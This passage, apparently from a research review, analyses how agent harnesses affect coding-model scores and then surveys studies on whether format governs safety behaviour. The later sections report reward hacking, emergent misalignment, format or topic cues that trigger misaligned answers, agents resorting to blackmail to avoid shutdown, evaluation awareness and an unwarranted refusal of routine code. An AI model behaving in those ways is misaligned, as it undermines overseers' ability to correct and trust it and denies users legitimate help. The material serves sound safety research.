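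Training on longer tasks might also help an agent in domains it has never seen. Liu, Guan and colleagues identified *planning complexity*, along with the amount of text in observations, as a property of training environments associated with better transfer. They measured it as the average length of 128 attempts per domain by a partly trained model, capping attempts at 50 steps and counting every failure as 50.

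| Training domain | Average length | Model's success rate | Sum of ranks on unseen domains (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 43.5 | 18.0% | 3 |
| Sokoban | 44.0 | 14.1% | 5 |
| WebShop | 33.9 | 38.3% | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 42.0 | 21.9% | 8 |

The two domains with the longest attempts transferred best, but the rank correlation between attempt length and transfer is only 0.6. Five of the 24 possible orderings of four domains would give a correlation at least that high.

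The measure is also a poor guide to how many turns a task needs. If the success rates in the table also hold for the 128 attempts, failed runs account for about 43 of the 44.0 steps in Sokoban's average, and successful runs took about 7 steps on average. The same calculation gives about 14 steps for SciWorld and ALFWorld and 8 for WebShop. The domains rank in the same order by failure rate as by average length, so the result could mean that harder training domains transfer better, whatever their length.

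Liu, Guan and colleagues ruled out the simpler explanation that Sokoban training preserved other skills only because the model had learned less from it. After they doubled the Sokoban training, the model's gain on Sokoban exceeded the gains of the models trained on WebShop and ALFWorld, and it still did better than those models on unseen domains. They did not vary planning complexity, because that would have meant changing the tasks.

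### Planning with and without a harness that asks for it

Some harnesses also shape how an agent spends its turns by asking for a plan before any edits. Thangarajah and colleagues suspect that coding models lose performance in unfamiliar harnesses partly because they have learned one harness's planning conventions. They distinguish *explicit planning*, writing a plan before starting work, from *implicit planning*, habits such as when to stop exploring and how to respond to a failure. Their software, DCAS, passes messages between an unmodified harness and any model, so they could run the same model in several harnesses.

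Thangarajah and colleagues first varied only the source of the plan. Qwen3-Coder-30B, working in Claude Code, solved 42.8% of SWE-bench Verified without a plan, 48.2% with its own plan and 57.8% with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They attribute the whole gain to the quality of the plan. The model had 100 turns for the repair in every case, but the planner could first spend up to 500 turns exploring the code. Part of the gain over the agent without a plan may therefore come from the extra exploration. A useful control would be an agent that gets the same number of additional turns but isn't asked for a plan.

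The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 576 successful Claude Code trajectories from a stronger model, GLM-4.7. Training on the planning phase alone raised the score without a plan to 53.8%, and asking for a plan did not raise it further (53.2%). After training on both planning and execution, the model scored 52.8% without a plan and 55.8% with one. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that a model learns to plan implicitly from planning data, but also needs execution data to learn to use an explicit plan.

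The experiment's results could have other explanations. The planning phase includes exploring the code with Claude Code's tools, so the model may have learned to use those tools or learned its teacher's search strategy. Training on execution alone would help separate these effects, but the study didn't include it.

The next table shows how the model trained on both phases performed in other harnesses.

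| Harness | Untrained, no plan | Untrained, own plan | Trained, no plan | Trained, own plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, as in training | 42.8% | 48.2% | 52.8% | 55.8% |
| OpenCode | 46.0% | 47.4% | 47.6% | 49.4% |
| mini-swe-agent | 35.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% | 42.4% |

Thangarajah and colleagues report gains of 3.4 points in OpenCode and 7.0 in mini-swe-agent as evidence that the planning skill transfers, but these figures compare the trained model with a plan to the untrained model without one. When neither model was asked for a plan, training added 10.0 points in Claude Code, the training harness, 1.6 in OpenCode and 3.8 in mini-swe-agent. Some of the benefit therefore transferred, but most of it did not. Asking for a plan still helped the trained model in all three harnesses.

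## Moving a trained model to a different harness

Most of the experiments so far changed one structural factor and kept the rest of the harness fixed. Moving a model from one coding tool to another changes the call syntax, tool names, observation layout, standing instructions and stopping rule all at once. The score under the new harness shows how much of the model's measured ability depends on the harness as a whole, but not which of these changes mattered.

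### Defining the gap

The *cross-harness gap* is the score under the harness used in training minus the score under another harness, on the same tasks. If *S*(*A*, *B*) is the score of a model trained under harness *A* and tested under harness *B*, the gap is

*G* = *S*(*A*, *A*) − *S*(*A*, *B*).

A large gap doesn't prove that the model depends on its training harness, because *B* may be a worse harness for any model. A score can also rise when a model moves to a new harness. Peng and colleagues trained a personal-assistant agent and tested it on Claw-Eval, a benchmark of office and everyday tasks. The model solved 59.6% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts under a simple harness, and the same model solved 73.9% under ZeroClaw, which they describe as a stronger harness.

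Testing the untrained model under both harnesses helps to separate the quality of a harness from its match with training. If *S*(0, *A*) and *S*(0, *B*) are the untrained scores, the corrected gap is

[*S*(*A*, *A*) − *S*(0, *A*)] − [*S*(*A*, *B*) − *S*(0, *B*)],

which is what training added under *A* minus what it added under *B*.

The correction can widen or narrow the gap, as it does in the planning experiment by Thangarajah and colleagues. When their model, trained in Claude Code, worked without a plan, the raw gap was 5.2 points for OpenCode and 13.6 for mini-swe-agent. The corrected gaps are 8.4 points for OpenCode and 6.2 for mini-swe-agent, because the untrained model was strongest in OpenCode and weakest in mini-swe-agent.

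### One teacher recorded under two harnesses

Peng and colleagues ran the cleanest experiment on whole harnesses. They used MiniMax-M2.5 as the teacher and took its successful repairs of bugs from SWE-rebench, a large collection of real GitHub issues with runnable tests. The two training sets each contained about 12,000 trajectories, one set recorded under mini-swe-agent and the other under OpenHands. They fine-tuned one model on each set with the same recipe, then tested both models on SWE-bench Verified under both harnesses.

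| Harness in training | Tested under mini-swe-agent | Tested under OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| OpenHands | 28.0% | 53.5% |

The model trained under mini-swe-agent scored 38.9 points lower when tested under a different harness, and the model trained under OpenHands scored 25.5 points lower. On average, the models scored 55.7% when the training and test harnesses matched and 23.5% when they didn't, a difference of 32.2 points. With 500 test tasks, each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance in the choice of tasks can't explain the difference.

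Each model was trained in one harness and tested in both, so the four scores also show how much of each gap comes from one harness being harder than the other. Averaged over the two models, scores were 6.7 points higher under mini-swe-agent than under OpenHands. A model that moves from mini-swe-agent to OpenHands loses the 32.2 points for the mismatch and another 6.7 for the harder harness, a total of 38.9. A model that moves the other way loses the same 32.2 points but gains 6.7 from the easier harness, a net loss of 25.5.

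Peng and colleagues instead suggest that OpenHands trajectories transfer slightly better because they expose richer tools and more structured observations. The two mismatched scores differ by 9.0 points, but the easier test harness accounts for 6.7 of them. The training data could explain only the remaining 2.3 points, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

The mismatched scores look even worse when compared with the untrained model's. Under OpenHands, the untrained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking resolved 22.0% of the tasks. The model trained on OpenHands trajectories scored 31.5 points higher under OpenHands, while the one trained on the same number of mini-swe-agent trajectories scored 3.0 points lower, a drop within the range of chance. Peng and colleagues don't name the starting model alongside the four scores, but the comparison is very probably fair because the experiment is one of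 a series on their Qwen3 agent, which started from this model.

So 12,000 demonstrations of bug repair did not measurably improve the model's bug repair under the other harness. The linear example predicts a fall back towards the untrained level, but because the two harnesses share a shell, a programming language and the same kind of task, it does not predict that almost nothing would carry over.

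The 28.0% cannot be checked in the same way, because Peng and colleagues do not report the untrained model's score under mini-swe-agent. The omission also affects their headline result, a 45.5-point gain from full training, because the starting score of 22.0% was measured with OpenHands and the final score of 67.5% with mini-swe-agent. With OpenHands used for both measurements, supervised fine-tuning raised the score by 40.1 points, to 62.1%.

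The scores also don't show how the model failed. Peng and colleagues attribute the losses to call format, observation structure and conventions about turns, all of which changed at once. The model trained under mini-swe-agent still repaired 19.0% of the bugs under OpenHands, so it must have written usable calls at least some of the time. A simple follow-up would be to automatically convert each bash block in its output into an `execute_bash` call and rerun the test. If the score rose to around 50%, malformed actions would explain most of the gap, whereas a score still near 20% would mean the model had been making worse decisions.

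Even strong models can have trouble with a harness's tool list. Peng and colleagues also tried Qwen3.5-397B as a teacher, but it occasionally called tools that OpenHands doesn't have. This was one reason they used only MiniMax-M2.5 on their largest source of tasks.

### What a model trained on both harnesses would add

Peng and colleagues conclude that no training set from a single harness can produce an agent that generalizes well across harnesses, and that training on several is necessary. Their controlled experiment supports the narrower claim that two single-harness training sets each failed to prepare a model for the other harness. The experiment didn't include a model trained on a mixture of the two, with say 6,000 trajectories from each harness, so it can't show what a mixture achieves with the same amount of data.

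After supervised fine-tuning on trajectories from both harnesses, the full agent, Orchard-SWE, scored 64.3% under mini-swe-agent and 62.1% under OpenHands, a difference of only 2.2 points. Only 12,213 of its training trajectories came from OpenHands, and these appear to be the same data that produced the 53.5% in the controlled experiment. If so, adding the mini-swe-agent trajectories raised the OpenHands score by 8.6 points, even though a smaller set of such trajectories gave no benefit under OpenHands when used alone.

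One explanation is that skill at repairing bugs carries over once the model has seen enough examples of the second format to apply it there. This fits the numbers, but the full training also added a second teacher, more tasks and parts of failed trajectories, any of which could have contributed.

The reinforcement learning that followed used only mini-swe-agent. It raised the model's score under that harness to 67.5%, but Peng and colleagues give no OpenHands score after this stage, which would show whether a final stage under one harness reopens a gap that mixed data had closed. There is some reason to check, because the same stage slightly lowered the model's score on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has similar tasks in other programming languages.

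### A harness that none of the models had used

Peng and colleagues also compared their agent with two open coding agents from other groups, Scale-SWE and OpenSWE-32B. They included Kimi-CLI, a command-line harness from Moonshot AI that none of the three projects had used to collect training data. These are the scores on SWE-bench Verified:

| Agent | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent | Kimi-CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
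| Scale-SWE | 64.0% | Malformed calls | Malformed calls |
| OpenSWE-32B | 62.4% | 54.9% | 3.6% |
| Orchard-SWE | 62.1% | 64.3% | 45.0% |

The three agents score almost the same under OpenHands. Under Kimi-CLI, OpenSWE-32B loses nearly all of its score, Scale-SWE can't be scored, and Orchard-SWE still scores 45.0%. Someone choosing between the agents by their published scores could not have predicted this difference. Orchard-SWE's drop of 19.3 points from its best score is also large, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that unseen harnesses remain a challenge for it.

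They attribute the other agents' failures to training under a single harness. That may be right, but the agents also differ in many other ways. OpenSWE-32B started from Qwen2.5-32B-Base, an older model without instruction training, while Scale-SWE started from the Instruct version of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Orchard-SWE from its Thinking version. Orchard-SWE also learned from two teachers on two collections of tasks. Without the starting models' scores under Kimi-CLI, we cannot calculate a corrected gap for any of the three. OpenSWE-32B's 3.6% could mean that training made its skill depend on one harness, or that its starting model could never have handled Kimi-CLI.

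Another result suggests that Orchard-SWE is more adaptable in general. When the harness stayed at mini-swe-agent and only the tasks changed, from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Multilingual, OpenSWE-32B fell from 54.9% to 28.7% and Orchard-SWE from 64.3% to 51.0%. The variety of harnesses is not an obvious explanation for coping better with other programming languages. Broader data or a better starting model could explain both this result and the one under Kimi-CLI. (The comparison isn't perfect, since Orchard-SWE had trained under mini-swe-agent and OpenSWE-32B apparently had not.)

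The results under mini-swe-agent are also hard to reconcile with a simple account of single-harness training. In the controlled experiment, moving from OpenHands to mini-swe-agent lowered the score by 25.5 points. The same move apparently lowered OpenSWE-32B's score by only 7.5 points, but left Scale-SWE unable to produce a valid call. A labelling problem may explain part of this discrepancy. The 62.4% comes from OpenSWE-32B's own developers, and Peng and colleagues place it under OpenHands here, but their main table of results appears to place it under SWE-agent. A small drop from SWE-agent would be less surprising, because mini-swe-agent is its simplified successor. The collapse under Kimi-CLI doesn't depend on which label is correct.

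Scale-SWE's result is a poor measure of its skill, because a model can't repair anything if the harness can't read its tool calls. Converting its calls to the harness's format might recover much of its score. The Qwen Team's format test found a similar problem with GLM-4.7, which never wrote a correct call in one coding harness but programmed well in others.

Peng and colleagues ran one more test under Kimi-CLI, on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where Orchard-SWE solved 20.1% of tasks and OpenSWE-32B solved none. This test changed both the tasks and the harness at once, so it can't isolate the effect of either. Running the two models from the controlled experiment under Kimi-CLI, along with a third trained on an equal mixture, would be far more informative than testing more agents with different training histories.

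### Imitation and reinforcement learning

All of the models in the controlled experiment learned by imitation. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a comparison with reinforcement learning. In its machine learning engineering tasks, an agent receives a data set and a goal, as in a Kaggle competition, writes code that trains a predictive model, and submits a file of predictions.

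Reinforcement learning is slow on such tasks because the agent's code may have to process millions of examples. Zhou and colleagues therefore generated 848 artificial tasks with 50 to 200 examples each, which cut the code's average running time from 196 seconds to 14. They trained Qwen3 models on these tasks with GRPO under a ReAct harness. For comparison, they fine-tuned other copies of the models on trajectories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced for 60 real tasks.

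They then tested the models on the 62 tasks of MLE-Dojo under two harnesses that differed from the one used in training: MLE-Agent, which is the benchmark's own, and AIDE, which repeatedly refines a solution. The table shows the percentage of tasks for which each model produced a valid submission.

| Test harness | Model size | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
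| MLE-Agent | 14 billion | 27.4% | 3.2% | 40.3% |
| MLE-Agent | 30 billion | 71.0% | 17.7% | 83.9% |
| AIDE | 14 billion | 74.2% | 62.9% | 75.8% |
| AIDE | 30 billion | 59.7% | 66.1% | 77.4% |

Zhou and colleagues didn't run MLE-Dojo under ReAct, so these results don't give a cross-harness gap. Comparing the models before and after training is more useful. Under MLE-Agent, fine-tuning lowered the 30-billion-parameter model's rate of valid submissions by 53.3 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by 12.9 points. In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, the fine-tuned model fell back to roughly its original level under the unfamiliar harness. Zhou and colleagues' fine-tuned model fell far below its original level, so fine-tuning had damaged something the model could already do.

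The damage was specific to MLE-Agent. Under AIDE, fine-tuning helped the 30-billion-parameter model and moderately hurt the 14-billion-parameter one. In a separate test on 22 other tasks, both fine-tuned models produced valid submissions at least 95.5% of the time under AIDE and under AIRA, another iterative harness. AIDE manages the search for better solutions itself and mainly uses the model to write code, which may leave fewer conventions for a model to get wrong. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

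A submission only has to be in the right form to count as valid, so this measure partly reflects formatting. The quality of the work followed the same pattern under MLE-Agent. On a scale that compares agents with human competitors, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 29.12 before training, 7.34 after fine-tuning and 38.56 after reinforcement learning. Under AIDE, however, the fine-tuned and reinforcement-trained models scored nearly the same, at 28.14 and 28.72.

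The difference cannot be credited entirely to the learning method. The fine-tuned models saw demonstrations for 60 tasks, while the reinforcement-trained models practised on 848. The reward also targeted the outcome in the table, because a valid output file earned 0.3 of a possible 1.0 however good its predictions were. A fairer experiment would fine-tune a model on the successful attempts of a reinforcement-trained one, so that both learned from the same tasks and a similar style of work.

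Zhou and colleagues trained models first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. These models did well under ReAct, with 90.9% to 95.5% valid submissions on the 22-task benchmark, but the paper reports their results only under that harness. Testing them under MLE-Agent would show whether reinforcement learning can recover the performance lost there through imitation.

The results do agree with the experiment on altered lookup tools, in which the supervised model ignored error messages and the reinforcement-trained one responded to them. An agent that notices a rejected call and tries another form has some chance of learning a new harness as it works. But reinforcement learning under one harness does not reliably prepare an agent for another. In ALFWorld, one of Kim and colleagues' GRPO agents did worse with merged tools after training than before.

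### Recent models that lose little

Some recent large models seem to move between harnesses with much smaller losses. DeepSeek-AI (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, tested its new model in eight configurations with the same sampling settings and tasks. The tasks came from DeepSWE v1.1, a software benchmark, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, and each agent could take up to 500 turns. The third column shows which configurations appear in the company's account of its reinforcement learning.

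| Harness | Family | Named in training | DeepSWE v1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | SWE-agent | No | 74.2% | 90.3% |
| Minimal mode | DeepSeek Harness | Yes | 72.6% | 90.6% |
| Standard mode | DeepSeek Harness | Yes | 70.5% | 85.8% |
| Claude Code | Claude Code | Yes | 69.8% | 88.0% |
| PTC mode | DeepSeek Harness | Yes | 67.6% | 85.8% |
| Pi | Pi | Yes | 66.2% | 86.1% |
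| Codex | Codex | No | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| OpenCode | OpenCode | Yes | 65.5% | 85.0% |

Scores across harnesses range from 65.5% to 74.2% on DeepSWE and from 84.1% to 90.6% on Terminal-Bench. These spreads of 8.7 and 6.5 points matter when choosing a harness, but they are much smaller than the 32.2-point difference from a mismatch in the controlled experiment. DeepSeek-AI concludes that the model's abilities don't depend on one harness's conventions, and considers this consistent with the variety of tools and interaction formats in the model's training data.

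Most of these harnesses were part of that training, so the scores mainly show that one model can learn to work well in several. The two that the company doesn't name, mini-swe-agent and Codex, are more relevant to transfer. Mini-swe-agent came first on DeepSWE and second on Terminal-Bench, while Codex came second to last on DeepSWE and last on Terminal-Bench. The two unnamed harnesses averaged 69.9% on DeepSWE and 87.2% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 68.7% and 86.9% for the six named ones.

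On average, the model did no better in its training harnesses than in the others, which is evidence against strong specialization to them. Two harnesses are a small sample, though, and the company may have trained the model in others that it doesn't list. mini-swe-agent is also the official harness for DeepSWE, so that benchmark's tasks may suit it. The harnesses ranked similarly on the two benchmarks (rank correlation of about 0.8), which suggests that some are better for this model whatever the task. The comparison included only one model, so it can't show whether the same harnesses would be better for other models.

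MiniMax tested MiniMax-M2.5 on SWE-bench Verified in Droid and OpenCode, two coding harnesses that the company says are outside the model's training distribution, and compared the model with Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Droid | OpenCode | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 79.7% | 76.1% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 75.9% | 3.0 |

Both models did worse in OpenCode than in Droid, and by nearly the same amount. A simple explanation is that Droid is the better harness for both models on this benchmark. A poor match between OpenCode and MiniMax-M2.5's training would not explain why another company's model lost almost as much. At most, differences in match would explain the 0.6-point gap between the two losses. In the controlled experiment, by contrast, each harness was much better for the model trained under it.

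However, the smaller model that Thangarajah and colleagues used did better in OpenCode than in Claude Code before training. A ranking of harnesses based on large models may therefore be wrong for small ones, so a developer who wants to correct for harness quality needs scores from the same starting model, or at least a similar one.

MiniMax-M2.5's main score of 80.2% comes from Claude Code, where MiniMax replaced the default system prompt. The model scored 0.5 points lower in Droid and 4.1 points lower in OpenCode, both with their default prompts. MiniMax's training framework lets it connect arbitrary agents to the model, partly to improve generalization across harnesses, but the company's account doesn't list the harnesses it used.

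MiniMax-M2.5 was also the teacher in the controlled experiment. It could work in several harnesses, but the models that imitated it under one harness lost 25.5 and 38.9 points when they moved to the other. Similarly, on machine learning tasks from MLE-Dojo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced valid submissions 91.9% of the time under MLE-Agent, while the 30-billion-parameter model that had imitated its work did so 17.7% of the time. Recordings of a teacher in a single harness don't show how it adapts to others, so imitation gives the student little opportunity to learn that flexibility.

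The companies that built DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and MiniMax-M2.5 reported the figures for those models, and neither reported a copy trained under only one harness. The small differences could therefore result from varied training, from the models' size and broad pretraining, or from both. The controlled experiment used a much smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, and a narrow set of demonstrations. These results therefore don't show whether single-harness training would still produce a large gap in a model as large as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

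## Whether the format also governs values and safety behaviour

Moving a model to another harness can lower its score and may also change how it treats rules, users or permissions. An agent might refuse a harmful request in one format but carry it out in another, even if its skills are the same in both.

### What would count as evidence

The cleanest test presents the same request, with the same stakes, in two formats. Suppose a model behaves badly in 30% of cases in one format and 5% in the other. As with a cross-harness gap, researchers have to subtract the difference found in a control, such as the same model before the training being studied. If the control's rates are 8% and 3%, training accounts for 20 of the 25 percentage points in the gap.

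Researchers also have to rule out loss of skill as the cause of harmful behaviour, since a confused model may do harm by accident or fail to notice that a request is harmful. One check is to ask the model, in the same format, whether the request would cause harm. If it answers correctly but helps anyway, its behaviour has changed even though it still understands the harm.

### Good conduct in chat, bad conduct as an agent

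The most realistic evidence comes from a study that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025. This summary follows the account in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). In a production reinforcement learning setting, Anthropic's models learned *reward hacking*, which means earning reward by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. They then misbehaved in other ways. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad habit to broader misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*.

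The Anthropic team next gave the models standard safety training, which rewards answers that people prefer, on chat-like prompts. Misalignment fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained in agentic tests. For example, an agent that misbehaved in 20% of runs before the safety training would still misbehave in up to 14% afterwards. The full test suite included agentic scenarios and realistic sessions in Claude Code.

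Another remedy, *inoculation prompting*, worked better. It adds a prompt during training that permits the unwanted behaviour, so that the model is less likely to associate that behaviour with breaking rules. It reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun to use it in training Claude. The team also tried a less resource-intensive version, rewriting recorded episodes to include the permission and fine-tuning a model on them, but misalignment persisted, especially in agentic tests.

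The tests of the successful version did not include the permission prompt. In smaller experiments, Dubiński and colleagues found that such a prompt can become a cue for misaligned behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them, then asked it unrelated questions with the same prompt present. 11.6% of its answers were misaligned when GPT-4.1 had written its own training examples, and 21.6% when another model had written them. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training examples also reduced the effect. Anthropic's model learned from its own attempts and reasoned throughout training, which may help explain its better result.

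Anthropic's study shows that safety training can succeed in one context and largely fail in another, but it doesn't show that the interaction format caused the difference. Chat and agentic tests also differ in their requests, tools, length and stakes, and the safety training prompts resembled only the chat tests.

### Bad conduct that depends on the training format

Smaller experiments change only the format. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. They asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would wish for. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

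The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers significantly more often when asked to answer the same questions in JSON or as a Python string. Dubiński and colleagues put the increase at 20% to 65% for prompts that evoke coding. Some other models seemed well behaved on the ordinary questions and gave misaligned answers only with the Python template.

Betley and colleagues found the same pattern without any code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to continue number sequences, using continuations from a model instructed to be evil. The more closely the structure of a test question resembled the training data, the more often the answers were misaligned. Copies trained on number sequences from an ordinary or helpful model gave almost no misaligned answers in any format, and the original GPT-4o gave none. The format therefore brings out something the model learned from the bad data, rather than producing misaligned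 answers by itself.

Dubiński and colleagues examined whether good training data removes the problem. In one experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. In a second, they trained on the insecure code first and the conversations afterwards. In a third, the training prompts asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. The last column of the table gives results for prompts that resembled the training data. In the first five rows, those prompts included a system prompt that told the model to write its answer as a Python string.

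| Training data | Model | Misaligned, ordinary prompt | Misaligned, prompt like the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% conversations | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% conversations | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% conversations | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% conversations | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
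| Insecure code, then 10,000 conversations | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

A small share of ordinary conversations made the model look safe under ordinary prompts but did much less for prompts in the coding format. Training on the conversations afterwards worked far better, leaving only 0.41% of answers unsafe. A safety test that never uses the training format could miss the problem in either case, but the problem is much smaller when the conversations come afterwards.

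These results largely meet the standard for evidence. The questions were identical, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the coding prompt. Lost skill is an unlikely explanation, because it would make answers muddled rather than malicious. In the teaching experiment, the researchers also excluded incoherent answers from the count. However, that experiment's test prompt mentioned a class and a legitimate purpose, so it changed some content along with the format. The effect also varied by model. GPT-4o's rate under the same prompt was only 0.3%.

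A layout unrelated to a behaviour can also become a cue for it. Dubiński and colleagues describe a data set that combines 90 questions whose answers match the biography of Adolf Hitler with 3,000 ordinary examples. Only the 90 questions came with an instruction to put the answer between two markers, so GPT-4.1 learned to treat that instruction as a cue. After training, the model behaved normally without the instruction, but with it, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of responses and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the open questions.

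A topic can have the same effect as a format. In another experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes in which all the fish dishes and no others contained poison. It later gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of prompts about being bored on a fishing trip and to none about being bored on a road trip. The model seems to learn whatever feature distinguishes the bad examples from the rest. If the practice tasks with exploitable scoring all ran under one harness, that harness could likewise trigger misaligned behaviour. These experiments used short fine-tuning on single questions, so they make this plausible for agents but don't demonstrate it.

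When all the fine-tuning data is insecure code, the format never varies, and the result resembles the linear example. The model shows some bad conduct in any format and more in the code format. Dubiński and colleagues propose the same division into an unconditional part and a part tied to context, and suggest that mixing in good data mainly removes the unconditional part.

The format of the training data may also affect how far bad conduct spreads. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) notes that bad medical, financial and sports advice causes more emergent misalignment than insecure code does. The three advice data sets share a format in which a user asks for help. The researchers rewrote the prompts of three data sets in other formats while keeping the content, and concluded that format alone can have a large effect on emergent misalignment.

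### Incidental features in commercial models

The fine-tuning experiments used deliberately bad data, but ordinary training data can also tie a model's behaviour to irrelevant features of the prompt. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, point out that developers assemble this data from separate sets, each meant to teach one behaviour. If the prompts in one set share a style, the model may learn to associate the behaviour with that style. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to write a routine function called `purchaseVoucher`, apparently because of the financial vocabulary.

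The researchers built an automated search for such failures and kept 75 results per model for each type. For unwarranted refusals, 100% of the results were real failures in four of the commercial models tested, 13% in Gemini 3 and 1% in Claude Opus 4.5. These percentages measure how easily a determined search finds failures, not how often users encounter them. Most types of failure still occurred in tens of percent of responses when the researchers rephrased the prompts, so they were not just products of particular wording.

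Murray and colleagues could trace the causes of failures only in Tülu 3, whose training data is public. They linked many of the failures to patterns in the supervised examples, and many of these patterns survived the reinforcement learning that followed. The features involved are part of the user's request, not a harness, and they correlate with a behaviour in the data rather than staying constant. The study therefore supports the general claim that safety behaviour can depend on irrelevant features, but it provides little evidence about harnesses.

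### Refusals and the chat template

One constant part of the format in most chat models is a short string of tokens that marks the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) studied this string's role in six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families.

Leong and colleagues compared harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length. When a request was harmful, the models' attention tended to shift from its words to the template tokens that follow it. In most of the models, the internal states at those tokens also affected the decision to comply or refuse considerably more than the states at the request itself. The researchers call this *template-anchored safety alignment* and argue that it makes safeguards brittle, because a decision that forms mostly in one place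 can fail there. An experimental defence that kept checking for harmful content while the model wrote its reply made attacks much less successful wherever they had worked before.

The template tokens come after the request, so a model can use them to collect information about it, and its decision still depends on what the user asked. The study didn't compare these models with others trained under varied templates, so it can't show that the constant template caused the anchoring. A model might reach its decision at the last tokens before its reply, whatever those tokens are.

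*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) offers some evidence that safety behaviour depends less on the template. It measured how strongly successive layers of several models separate malicious requests from normal ones. Switching from a general-purpose template to each model's own default changed the results only slightly, and the paper concludes that the models' refusals depend on content alone. The two findings are compatible, because a model could recognise harm under many templates and still combine the information at whichever template tokens precede its reply. Neither finding shows whether a chat model still refuses harmful requests when it becomes an agent.

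### From answering questions to acting

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that a model's refusals and other good conduct may well not carry over when it runs inside a harness. Many safety tests describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. Drawing conclusions about agents from these tests means assuming that the answers hold for the same model inside a harness and across real situations. The paper concentrates on the first assumption.

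It illustrates the difference with a model that is about to be replaced. The questionnaire version states that the model's weights will be retired tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then asks whether it would. An agent in the same position would see a file browser, a fire-safety policy, chat messages about lunch, and a cheerful email that mentions a new version, with nothing to indicate that it faced a moral choice.

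Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young divide the differences into four dimensions and cite evidence for each.

| Dimension | How an agent differs from a questioned model | Example of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | It reads long, mixed streams of information, not a short description that highlights the moral issue | Models often change their answers after irrelevant changes to a prompt |
| Outputs | It composes its own sequences of actions instead of choosing from a list | One model with tools answered 27.3% of a set of time-related questions, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without them |
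| Continual interaction | It acts over many steps and responds to feedback | Models become less reliable in long interactions, and earlier errors make later ones more likely |
| Internal processing | The harness adds memory and prompts the model to plan | A simple harness raised success at a number puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74% |

Most of these examples show that a harness changes what a model can do, which makes a change in conduct more likely but doesn't demonstrate one. Two studies that the paper cites, by Andriushchenko and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues, provide more direct evidence. Both found that models that usually refuse harmful requests in chat often carry them out as agents, even when no one tries to trick them. This is close to the ideal comparison because the model is the same and the requests are alike, but it doesn't show which of the four dimensions is responsible.

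The paper also cites an experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which agents used blackmail in up to 96% of cases to avoid a shutdown. The experiment had no matching chat condition, so it can't show whether the format affected this behaviour. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and regard the assumption as an open empirical question.

They extend the argument from tests to training. Common methods of safety training compare short text replies to a single prompt, so the training data resembles a questionnaire more than agent work. Training agents inside a harness would help but might not be enough, because other companies put the same model into harnesses its developer doesn't control, and good conduct would have to carry over to all of them.

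### Recognising a test from its format

A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. *Evaluation awareness*, the ability to distinguish a test from real use, matters for safety if models behave better when they think someone is checking. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. That figure alone doesn't show which cues revealed the tests.

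Format is an obvious possible explanation, because tests often share a layout that real users rarely produce. Earlier researchers had trained *probes*, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal states, to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary user prompts. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained such a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested it on prompts that varied purpose and format independently. For one group of prompts, another model rewrote real user requests as benchmark-style questions.

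| Prompts | Labelled "test" by the standard probe | Labelled "test" by the probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test questions, conversational format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests, conversational format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

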